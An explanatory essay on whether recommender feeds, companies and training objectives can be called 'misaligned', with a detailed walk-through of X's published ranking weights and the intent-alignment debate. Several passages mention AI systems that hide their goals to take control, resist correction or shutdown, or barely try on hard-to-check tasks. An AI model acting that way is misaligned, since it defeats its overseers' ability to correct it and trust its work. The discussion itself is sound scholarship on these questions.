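# Calling recommender systems and other processes without agents misaligned

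## What gets called misaligned when no one is trying to do anything

In writing about artificial intelligence, a system is aligned, roughly, if it does what people want, or if it wants what they want. Otherwise it is misaligned. The word "misaligned" is common in warnings about advanced AI that might come to pursue goals of its own. But writers also apply it to things that do not obviously pursue anything, such as the software that orders a social media feed, a company that runs on profit figures, or the procedure that trains a language model. It is unclear whether such statements are literally true and, if they are, whether "misaligned" means the same thing in them as it does in warnings about advanced AI.

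In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". These feeds are produced by recommender systems, which choose and order the posts each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. Altman granted that they are very good at keeping people scrolling and that they track users' short-term preferences, but he objected that they succeed by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technology ethicist Tristan Harris was already describing platforms that optimize for attention as misaligned with human wellbeing and dignity in 2017.

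The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applied the word to organizations in his 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he wrote of "corporations as misaligned entities". On his account, society wants companies to provide useful goods and services without doing harm. That is hard to enforce directly, so people give companies the measurable goal of maximizing profit while obeying the law. Bengio thinks this works reasonably well, but it goes wrong when a company pollutes and pays the fine because the fine costs less than the pollution earns, or when it lobbies for laws that let it earn more without doing anyone more good. He offered this as an analogy to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "Misaligned Economy" without the analogy.

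The remaining case is the training of language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that developers train such a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on pages from the internet, while users want it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. Because these aims differ, they write, "we say that the language modeling objective is misaligned". Here "misaligned" describes a formula for scoring predictions, although the same paper also describes the resulting models as not aligned with their users.

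In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call tests "misaligned" when their scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, though a marking scheme has no intentions. Most of the tests that developers use to compare language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing someone's birthday, it scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

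### Objective, proxy and standard

These complaints have a common structure, and four terms are enough to describe it.

An *optimization process* is one that reliably moves a system towards states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anything involved wants those states. Training a model is an optimization process because a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers in the direction that improves the score. So is a company's practice of promoting whichever managers raise their sales figures, even if no manager understands the pattern.

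A process's *objective* is the measure it actually pushes up or down. A company's mission statement is not its objective if pay and promotion depend on quarterly sales. In software, the objective is usually easier to find because engineers have to write it out. Jonathan Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, describes it as code that defines how good a hypothetical output would be. In model training, it is usually a loss function, a formula on which lower scores are better.

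A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Platforms cannot observe satisfaction directly, so they record engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Many have since moved from immediate clicks to "long-term value", but *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that they mostly measure this by retention or sustained engagement, which are also behavioural proxies. *Culture in the Code* (2026) adds that engineers build objectives as proxies for goals, which are themselves imperfect representations of values. A process can therefore meet its stated goal and still miss what people valued, if the goal represented it poorly.

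Finally, there is the *standard* people judge the process against. The process itself doesn't determine this standard, and writers on feeds choose different ones. Altman uses what people collectively want over the long term. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses each person's second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, and concludes that recommenders "foster volitional misalignment by design". *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) uses the institution's aims instead, and proposes a method for news publishers to steer recommendations towards aims such as diversity or their own editorial values. Whether a recommender counts as misaligned can depend on which standard is chosen. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *Position* that a recommender that maximizes clicks may be working just as its designers wish while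 critics call it misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness. The claim that a feed is misaligned is therefore incomplete without a stated standard.

A change that Facebook announced in early 2018 illustrates these terms. In Stray's reconstruction, the standard was users' well-being, and the proxy was the number of interactions that people in a survey panel reported as meaningful. The company then built a model to predict such interactions and added the model's predictions to the objective of the News Feed's ranking code. Facebook estimated that related changes to its video product had cut time spent on Facebook by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. Stray takes this as a sign that the objective had shifted. Whether well-being rose is unknown, because Facebook published no account of it.

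### Goodhart's law

What makes proxies risky is that they can stop tracking the thing they stand for once someone acts on them. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the point in 1975 about statistical regularities, which, in the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is shorter: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. (Steven Kerr made a related point about rewards in organizations in the same year.)

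In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that maximizes its number of publications as a proxy for successful research. At first the research improves, since people who publish more are also finding out more. But time is limited, and the number of publications doesn't measure originality or significance. Members of the department begin to publish many variations on one paper, and the number keeps rising while the research gets worse.

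Neth also gives a numerical example. Suppose two things matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and total value is x + y. Resources are limited, so only combinations with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 are possible, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so a process increases only x. It starts at x = 3 and y = 3, for a total of 6. Some resources are unused at first, so x can grow without reducing y until the total reaches about 6.6. After that, x can rise only if y falls. The process ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

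If the optimization had started at x = 2 and y = 2, though, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25. The proxy and the end point are the same in both cases, but the optimization did harm in one and helped slightly in the other. So knowing that a feed or a company optimizes a proxy isn't enough to show that it is making anything worse. That depends on how far the process has gone and what it has had to give up along the way.

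Neth uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. It represents optimization as a sequence of possible states that converges on one where the proxy is highest. The model includes no one's wants and leaves open what drives the sequence.

### Why the usage is puzzling

In many writings on AI safety, "misaligned" describes a system's motives. Jha and colleagues trace one such line of work, on the fear that AI systems will take control from humans by hiding their long-term objectives until people can no longer interfere. Bengio speaks this way too, saying that AIs "have goals that we did not put in" and that these goals go against our instructions (World Economic Forum, 2026). The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, introduced a conversation between Harris and Bengio with a question about models that acquire their own goals, "misaligned" with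 the outcomes people need. Bengio has also applied the idea to companies, and Harris's circle has used the word for feeds as well as models.

Feeds, companies and training runs seem to have no such motives, though some people dispute this. Consider a field experiment that *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes. A large short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night use went up instead, as did use overall, and the increase lasted. The explanation that the researchers propose and test is undramatic. The campaign changed which videos people saw, people responded in new ways, and their responses gave the recommender evidence it had previously lacked. It then matched videos to users better than before. The campaign's designers wanted people to go to bed, and nothing in the explanation requires software that wanted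 them to stay up. (Whether the users were worse off, the study leaves open.)

Altman seems to have had this kind of harm in mind when he warned a summit in Dubai about "very subtle societal misalignments" through which things go horribly wrong with "no particular ill intention" (Fortune, 2024). If no one needs to intend the harm, "misalignments" cannot mean bad motives, at least in that warning.

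Even so, the language of motives is hard to avoid. In his post, Altman writes that feed algorithms understand their users. The key points at the top of *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), describe reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, as "relentlessly" chasing imperfect metrics. A reader could take either phrase literally or figuratively, and the same is true of "misaligned".

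### Four answers

Suppose that a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, and that the better it does this, the less satisfied its users are on reflection. Suppose also that neither the company's staff nor anything in the software is aiming at that result. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the feed is misaligned with its users.

On one view, a process without an agent can be literally misaligned, because alignment is a relation between a thing and a standard, and a thing doesn't need goals to have that relation. A car's wheels, for example, can be out of alignment. Jha and colleagues write that "'Alignment' is a binary relation", although they go on to separate several concepts of AI alignment. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to this view. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and apply the same definition to AI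 systems, economies and states.

Others hold that only things that try to do something can be aligned or misaligned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. If that is what the word means, calling the feed misaligned is an error, or at best loose talk, and it would be better to say that the feed is harmful or that the company chose a bad metric.

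Or the speaker may never have meant the word literally. Someone who says "the market is nervous" tells people something true about prices, and objecting that markets have no nerves would miss the point. On this reading, the speaker is likewise inviting the listener to think of the feed as if it had aims at odds with the user's. This reading best fits Bengio's remarks about corporations, which he describes as an analogy.

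The last answer is that the sentence is literally true, but in a separate sense of "misaligned", *objective mismatch*. A process is misaligned in this sense when doing better on its objective makes it do worse, or no better, by the standard people use to judge it. Kristina Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, defines functional misalignment similarly, as a systematic mismatch between what platforms' algorithms optimize and the human goals they are supposed to serve, and she calls it "functional, not intended". Nathan Lambert (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, had earlier used "objective mismatch" for language-model training in which better scores on the reward do not bring better performance. People who give this answer agree with the relational view that the sentence is true, but they think "misaligned" has more than one meaning, much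 as "healthy" has different but connected meanings in "a healthy child" and "a healthy diet".

The four views differ most clearly over whether the feed belongs on a list of misaligned AI systems. Suppose the first entry is a system that conceals its goals from the people who run it. On the relational view, the feed belongs on the list for the same reason as that system. If only things that try to do something can be misaligned, adding the feed is a mistake. If the usage is figurative, the feed doesn't belong on the list either, though there was nothing wrong with the remark that prompted someone to add it. If "misaligned" has a separate sense for objective mismatch, the feed belongs on a separate list of systems that are misaligned in that sense.

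## How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A large recommender is a chain of programs, and people set many of its numbers by hand, so someone who calls a feed misaligned could be talking about any of several things. The chain at X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to examine because X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X released versions in January, May and August 2026, and the August release included the weights it uses to rank posts. Facebook's feed works in a broadly similar way. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes software that gathers the posts a user could see, then uses thousands of signals, such as past likes and comments, to predict which ones the user will find most interesting.

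### Gathering posts and predicting actions

When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, the software first finds posts that might go in it. According to the description X (2026) published with its May code, one program supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches posts from everyone else. The second program represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked, leaving a few thousand candidates out of millions.

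Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate. X's May description lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* also describes predicted viewing time as a significant part of Facebook's recommendations.

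X designed the model so that it cannot compare candidates. A post's probabilities depend on the user's history and the post itself, so they stay the same whichever other posts are candidates. This lets X reuse its scores for three minutes, so refreshing the feed quickly often brings back much the same posts.

### The scoring formula

The software now multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

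score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Suppose post A is a photograph of a sunset and post B is an angry complaint about parking. The model predicts that one user has a 10 percent chance of liking A and smaller chances of commenting on it or sharing it. It predicts that the same user is less likely to like B than A, but more likely to comment on it or share it.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
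|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.82 |

With equal weights, A ranks slightly above B. If a comment counts for 15 times as much as a like and a share for 30 times as much, B scores 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.82 and A scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55. The order reverses even though the predictions are the same and nobody has retrained the model.

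X's own weights are less lopsided, but they also favour B. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the August values: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 2 for an ordinary share, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. If comments count as replies and shares as ordinary shares, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.37. Some weights are negative, including −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. If the user had a little over a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting B and no chance of reporting A, A would again rank above B.

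Each weight in X's ranking formula multiplies the probability that one viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. After the August release, many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Reports are also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a typical post, the like term adds 0.01 to its score. The chance of a report would then be below 0.002 percent, and the report term would subtract less than 0.005. An action may have a large weight because it is rare and would otherwise hardly affect the score, not necessarily because the company cares a great deal about it.

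Companies also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out about Twitter's 2023 release. The formula published then seemed to leave out passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. The institute welcomed this, because people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share. By August 2026 X's formula included time spent looking, at 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 seconds would add as much as a like predicted with certainty. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports one reading of the 2023 formula in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. In August 2026 it counted as much as five reposts. Facebook has also revised how much emoji reactions and videos count, according to leaked documents summarized in *How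 Facebook Fills the Feed*.

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of X's releases by a user named Mick, tracks the weight on "Not interested", which went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Both steps are exactly 10 percent, which suggests that staff were adjusting the number by hand. After 24 November it reached −55.72. Measured in likes, however, the penalty fell from 86.4 to 78.7, because the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the scores, since doubling every weight would leave that order unchanged.

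### From scores to a screen

X adjusts the ranking after scoring the posts. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent, down to a minimum of 25 percent for later posts. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent. Another step makes the selection more varied but lowers its total score. X may also move one post from a small account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that little-known authors get some viewers.

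The software selects 50 posts, checks them again for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35. The program that places advertisements can then reorder ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside content X considers safe for brands. A post's final position may depend partly on what advertisers will accept, even though the scoring formula doesn't include this.

The system then logs what the user does. These records become part of the user's history at the next request, and companies typically use them to train later versions of the model. (Some recommenders use reinforcement learning instead, which can reward results over a longer period.) But the log contains reactions only to posts that the user saw. If the feed never shows someone posts about gardening, it collects no direct evidence on whether that person would like them. The current ranking therefore affects what later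 models can learn. According to its researchers, this is how the sleep-reminder campaign backfired.

X restricts which reactions can affect later rankings. Antipov explains that a block or report counts only if the post reached the user through the home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together shouldn't be able to lower its ranking this way.

### What language models have changed at X

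Twitter's 2023 system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand, according to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*. In May 2026 X announced that it had removed all of them. Its ranking model is now a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and X adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released. The ranker takes a record of what the user has done and predicts how the user will react to a new post, rather than predicting the next word.

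X also uses AI to classify posts, for example by topic or as spam. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A check based on Grok assigns these labels. For posts with the reply label, X says that "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." With weights of 1, 15 and 30, this would cut post B's score from 1.82 to 0.92, still ahead of A. If B also had the share label, its score would fall to 0.02. Mick found that X's software now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the switch that turns on the penalty isn't in the public code, so the penalty may not be active yet.

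The labels are a response to Goodhart's law. Once replies raise a post's score, authors have a reason to fish for them. A model that can read the post may detect some of these attempts, which a formula that only adds up predicted replies cannot do.

The change has also made the predictor harder to inspect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that the transformer-based code is less transparent than it seems. Earlier code, on his reading, openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. A preference that a transformer had learned from data would not appear as a line of code. Publishing the weights, as X did in August, makes the scoring formula easier to inspect, but a learned preference would still be hard to find.

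### Four layers that could be misaligned

A feed like this contains at least three optimization processes, each with its own objective. Training lowers the predictor's loss. At every request, the ranking software looks for posts with high scores, which depend on the weights. Over months, experiments raise whatever metric the company uses to choose between versions of the feed. The company's aims are a fourth layer behind these three.

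For a prediction p that a user will comment, the predictor's usual loss is −log p if the user comments and −log(1 − p) if not. The average loss is lowest when p matches how often users really comment. If they comment on 6 in 100 posts like B, the best prediction is 0.06. Suppose the model gets every probability right, but most people who comment on B are annoyed by it and later wish they hadn't seen it. With weights of 1, 15 and 30, B still comes first, so the ranking serves these users badly even though the predictions are accurate. A worse predictor might have served them better. If it had wrongly put the chances of a comment and a share at 0.01 each, B would have scored 0.47 and A would have come first.

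In that case it is natural to blame the weights, and the company could change them without touching the predictor. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* shows in more detail how a ranking can change while the predictor stays the same. Its method multiplies each article's probability, as predicted by a trained news recommender, by the share that editors want the article's category to have, divided by the share the model gives that category. If the model gives crime 30 percent and the editors want 15, every crime article's probability is halved before the software rescales the list. On logged data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, moving the recommendations towards the editors' own mix of categories slightly improved a standard measure of how well the ranking predicts clicks, while moving them towards equal shares for all categories generally made it worse.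 The researchers had not yet tried the method on live readers, so its long-term effects are unknown.

But reweighting has limits. If the model predicts only likes, comments and shares, no choice of weights can separate an angry comment from a grateful one. Separating them would require changing what the formula counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, where they trace the misalignment they describe to tensions between values within engagement.

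Before settling on weights, companies usually show one version of the feed to a random group of users and another version to a second group, then compare the results. Suppose a company tests equal weights against 1, 15 and 30. The second group writes more comments, but fewer of its members are still using the app three months later. The company will adopt the new weights if it judges the test by comments, but keep the old ones if it judges by how many people stay. The candidate weights and the accuracy of the predictor are the same either way, so a complaint about the result is a complaint about the metric. Outsiders can rarely tell which metric a company used, because a list of weights doesn't include it. A company could also judge a test by survey answers, and X's code does reserve a place in the feed for an occasional survey.

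The fault may also lie in the company's aims. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that when X released its code in August, Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, said the company wants a system that people like and trust and that feels fair. If that is X's aim and users still dislike what they see, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the weights or the metric. But another company might want as much advertising revenue as possible and so choose time spent as its metric. If its predictor were accurate and its weights suited the metric, the feed would be doing what the company built it to do, even if users were worse off.

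In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe alignment as a concern with whether AI systems enact the intentions of both their designers and their users. The advertising company's feed would enact its designers' intentions but not its users'.

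## The view that only things that try can be misaligned

Someone could accept every complaint about the advertising company's feed and still object to calling it misaligned. The company is trying to sell advertising, and its engineers are trying to increase the time people spend on the feed, but the ranking software doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. If alignment depends on what something is trying to do, the software can be neither aligned nor misaligned.

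In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. His example is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realize that the operator would mind it. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about the operator's tastes would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

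The definition is ambiguous, and Christiano uses an example to show which reading he means. Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. On the de re reading, the AI is aligned if it is trying to get the thing the operator in fact wants. It isn't, because the operator wants oranges. On the de dicto reading, the AI is aligned if it has the aim "do what the operator wants". It does have that aim, and buying apples is a mistaken way of pursuing it. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so an aligned AI can buy the wrong fruit. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI could buy oranges, if it did so only to keep the operator trusting it with money.

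### Why motives might deserve their own word

The definition separates whether a system is trying to help from whether it is able to. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who defended this split, thought most of the danger lay in a system's motives. A system that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but he considered those much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He also expected such a system to recognize that it should hold off on drastic, irreversible actions until people understood their own values better.

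Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a similar line. He calls behaviour that an AI's designers did not intend misaligned only if it comes from problems with the system's objectives. If a trading program is trying to make money but loses it because it predicted a share price wrongly, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee, possibly a very capable one, stealing from the company than like an employee giving a bad presentation.

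A feed with badly chosen weights can also be very good at producing a result nobody wanted, so competence at the wrong thing doesn't set agents apart. In the example of the sunset and the parking complaint, the more accurate predictor served users worse. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination suggests a better reason for treating agents separately. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. A capable agent with the wrong goals might try to prevent its own correction, because correction would interfere with those goals. If X's engineers lower the weight on replies, the software simply ranks posts by the new weights, whereas an agent that wanted replies might look for another way to get them. It seems reasonable to want a word for systems that could work against their own correction, and a word that also covers feeds wouldn't distinguish them.

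Christiano gives another reason to distinguish motives from metrics. He thinks it is a mistake to infer a machine-learning system's motives from the objective that developers trained it on. Evolution optimized human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it, since many of them use contraception. A training objective that poorly matches what people want is therefore weak evidence that the trained system has bad motives, or any motives at all.

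He also thinks that much wider definitions include too much. If "alignment" covers whatever helps advanced AI produce good outcomes, then nearly everyone in the field can say they work on it, including people who simply make AI more capable and believe this will turn out well.

### What follows for a feed

Christiano remarked that it becomes hard to talk about alignment when a system's capabilities are very low. If an assistant can't recognize its operator or communicate with them, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with them. X's ranking software looks like such a case. It predicts, weights and adds, and none of these steps looks like an attempt to do what the user wants or to do something else.

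On this view, the feed is neither aligned nor misaligned with its users, however much harm it does. Similarly, a stone cannot see but isn't blind, because only the kind of thing that could see can be blind. Altman could be right that feeds override people's long-term preferences and still be wrong to call them misaligned AI.

This verdict assumes that "misaligned" means "trying to do something other than what the operator wants". Christiano doesn't always define it that way. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he called a system misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, that includes the feed and the stone. He probably didn't mean to include them, since he was talking about AI systems that work for people as employees do, and his example was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. But anyone who wants to avoid calling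 feeds misaligned needs the stricter wording.

Even if the software were trying to do something, whether it was misaligned would depend on whose wishes count. A feed's operator is presumably the company, so software that tried to keep people scrolling because the company wanted that would be aligned with its operator. A critic would have to specify that it was misaligned with its users. Carlsmith similarly judges behaviour by what the designers intended. The advertising company's feed does what its designers intended, so its behaviour isn't misaligned in his sense, whether or not the software has objectives of its own.

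Carlsmith worries about systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people use "trying" so loosely. They will say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but not that it is planning to. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not plan in this sense, but he thinks AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as planning unless it uses plans to choose its own actions. X's ranker scores each post without comparing it with the others, so it presumably doesn't plan either, though other recommenders may be harder to classify.

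However, this restriction has a gap, because Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour mentions objectives but not plans. He applies it to a system controlling an electrical grid whose faulty objectives lead it, in certain storms, to send power to only one of two towns, and he doesn't say that this system plans. He also compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target, which seems closer to a thermostat than to someone planning a trip. Suppose X wants a feed that people like and trust, but its weights produce one that they dislike. The result is unintended, and the fault lies in a formula that engineers would call the objective. If that formula counts as the system's objective, the feed's behaviour is misaligned by Carlsmith's definition. To exclude such cases, he would have to add that the system itself must pursue the objective, which is probably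 what he has in mind.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell problems with objectives from other problems, and suggests that people could, if necessary, talk about unintended behaviour instead of alignment. His later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses a more specific term. An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or trying to escape from the environment it runs in. Recommender feeds do none of the things on his list, except possibly manipulating users.

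### Was InstructGPT trying to help?

Language models are harder to classify than feeds. In an online exchange, Christiano compared GPT-3, a large OpenAI model that predicted text, with InstructGPT, the version that Ouyang and colleagues trained further, using human feedback, to follow instructions. He said InstructGPT was the more aligned of the two. He thought that on many inputs GPT-3 was not trying to do what the user wanted, while InstructGPT was, to the extent that it was trying to do anything at all.

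A critic replied that InstructGPT was more capable but no more aligned. The critic thought GPT-3 was mainly producing text that resembled its training data, which is why starting a prompt with "you are Albert Einstein" could improve its answers. In the critic's view, training on human feedback had probably left most of this process unchanged and added a few tendencies, and if something inside InstructGPT did correspond to an intention, nobody knew what its goal was. Little of this disagreement was about how the models behaved, so more examples of their behaviour would not have settled it.

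Christiano conceded part of the point. When a user asks InstructGPT to summarize a story, the model could be trying to summarize the story, or it could be treating the request as evidence of what the user wants and trying to do that. The de dicto reading of his definition depends on this difference. He agreed that the model wasn't smart enough for the difference to be consistently meaningful, and that in this sense one might say his definition didn't really apply. He more often asked whether a model was "malign", meaning that it was optimizing for something despite knowing that people wouldn't like it. This test isn't much easier to apply to a feed. X's ranker predicts how likely a user is to tap "not interested", but it is unclear whether that amounts to knowing what the user dislikes.

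Christiano did agree with the critic about one system, a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had built to continue stories without anyone getting injured. One part generated text like its training data, and another detected whether a continuation involved an injury. The critic said that this combination did not intend to avoid injuries. A feed also combines predictors with filters. If that combination did not create an intention in Redwood's system, it is hard to see why it would at X.

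Later writers apply the word to language models more readily, though they reach different verdicts. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagrees, and blames the misalignment mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check work in training. It adds that models often seem to barely try on the tasks that are hardest to check. Both verdicts make sense under Christiano's definition, because people can now give a model a long piece of work and ask whether it made an honest attempt, which they don't ask of X's ranker.

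### Replies to the narrow definition

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that Christiano's definition moves urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", where people will take them less seriously. His examples included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also worried that AIs could corrupt human values while trying to help, for instance by offering options that parts of human motivation cannot resist, "like more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction". An AI aligned in Christiano's sense could therefore do to people what Altman says feeds do.

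Christiano partly gave way after Dai's objection. He had written that he liked broader definitions less because they included problems he considered much less urgent. He now said that he shouldn't have written this, and that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. He still wanted to discuss the problems separately because he thought they were different. That is a good reason to have a term for motives, but it doesn't show that the term has to be "alignment". Christiano had said in his original post that he had no strong view on whether it should be, and with Filan he used the more specific "intent alignment".

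Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, challenged the distinction between a bad motive and an honest mistake. She described a program that watches what people do, infers what they want, and then pursues that, but whose assumptions about human behaviour are so poor that what it infers is entirely wrong. Kosoy argued that whether the program is trying to do what people want and failing, or trying to do something else, depends partly on how one interprets it. Shah thought that the program as she described it was not aligned, but he admitted to some fuzziness.

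Her objection applies to feeds. The company could describe its ranker as trying to show people what they want, with clicks as evidence, which would make the ranker aligned but incompetent. A critic could describe the same code as trying to get clicks, and then it would be misaligned. Christiano's defenders can reply that the code isn't trying to do either, which is plausible for a simple ranker. But they still need a way to choose between such descriptions for systems capable enough to try to do something.

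Systems with several parts raise a further difficulty. Dai imagined an AI that imitates a well-meaning person and can question a superintelligent question-answering machine. It asks a careless question, and the machine does something disastrous while answering. Shah called this a failure of the imitation's competence, but he thought that the whole system had no single motive to assess. Christiano did assess the whole system and said it was not aligned in situations where it would ask such questions. A platform with well-meaning staff and harmful ranking software has a similar structure. If Christiano's answer carries over, the platform might be misaligned even though its software, taken alone, is not. But he also said that it may make no sense to describe a system as trying to do something when its parts work toward different ends, and many companies are like that.

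Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used "aligned" more broadly. One of them argued that an "aligned person" sounds like someone who will behave in the right ways, not necessarily someone who wishes others well. There are plainer words for good motives, such as "well-intentioned". This writer suggested distinguishing intent alignment from "outcome alignment". A contributor to *Don't call it AI alignment*, a forum discussion, likewise defended "AI alignment" as a name for the technical side of getting good outcomes, but granted that this conflicts with other uses. Another participant found it incongruous to call an AI aligned if it desperately wanted to kill everyone and behaved well only because it could not get away with it. The MIRI writer replied that this sounded like a lot of political alliances.

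### Where the term came from

The idea is older than the word "misaligned". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that if a machine learns to win war games under rules for victory that do not match what a country really wants, it may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until it almost drowns him. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* quotes both passages for their overlap with later writing on AI risk. Wiener blames the rules for victory and does not mention the machine's motives, which resembles current complaints about feeds. But his machine chooses its moves in order to win, so Carlsmith would probably count it as a planner along with AlphaGo.

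According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a forum discussion, Shapiro and Shachter wrote about "value alignment" in a little-noticed 2002 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. A MIRI staff member recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined?* that MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. In this account, Russell suggested the term, and MIRI dropped "value" so that people wouldn't mistake teaching values to a machine for the whole of alignment. Another contributor asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not coined the name.

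Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it to him in an email thread. He took it to mean the problem that an AI might not do what its developers want. In 2018 Shah started a newsletter on AI alignment and the Alignment Forum opened. OpenAI later had an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on alignment. Russell tried names such as "provably beneficial AI" before settling on "the problem of control".

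Dai and Christiano each argued that this history supported his own view. Dai pointed to a MIRI definition of alignment as the study of how to build advanced machine intelligences that produce good outcomes in the real world. Christiano misread its date and at first thought it came after his own definition, but later agreed that it came first. He replied that MIRI's 2014 paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and that MIRI's writers habitually talked about pointing an AI in the right direction, which suggests that they too were thinking mostly about the AI's goals.

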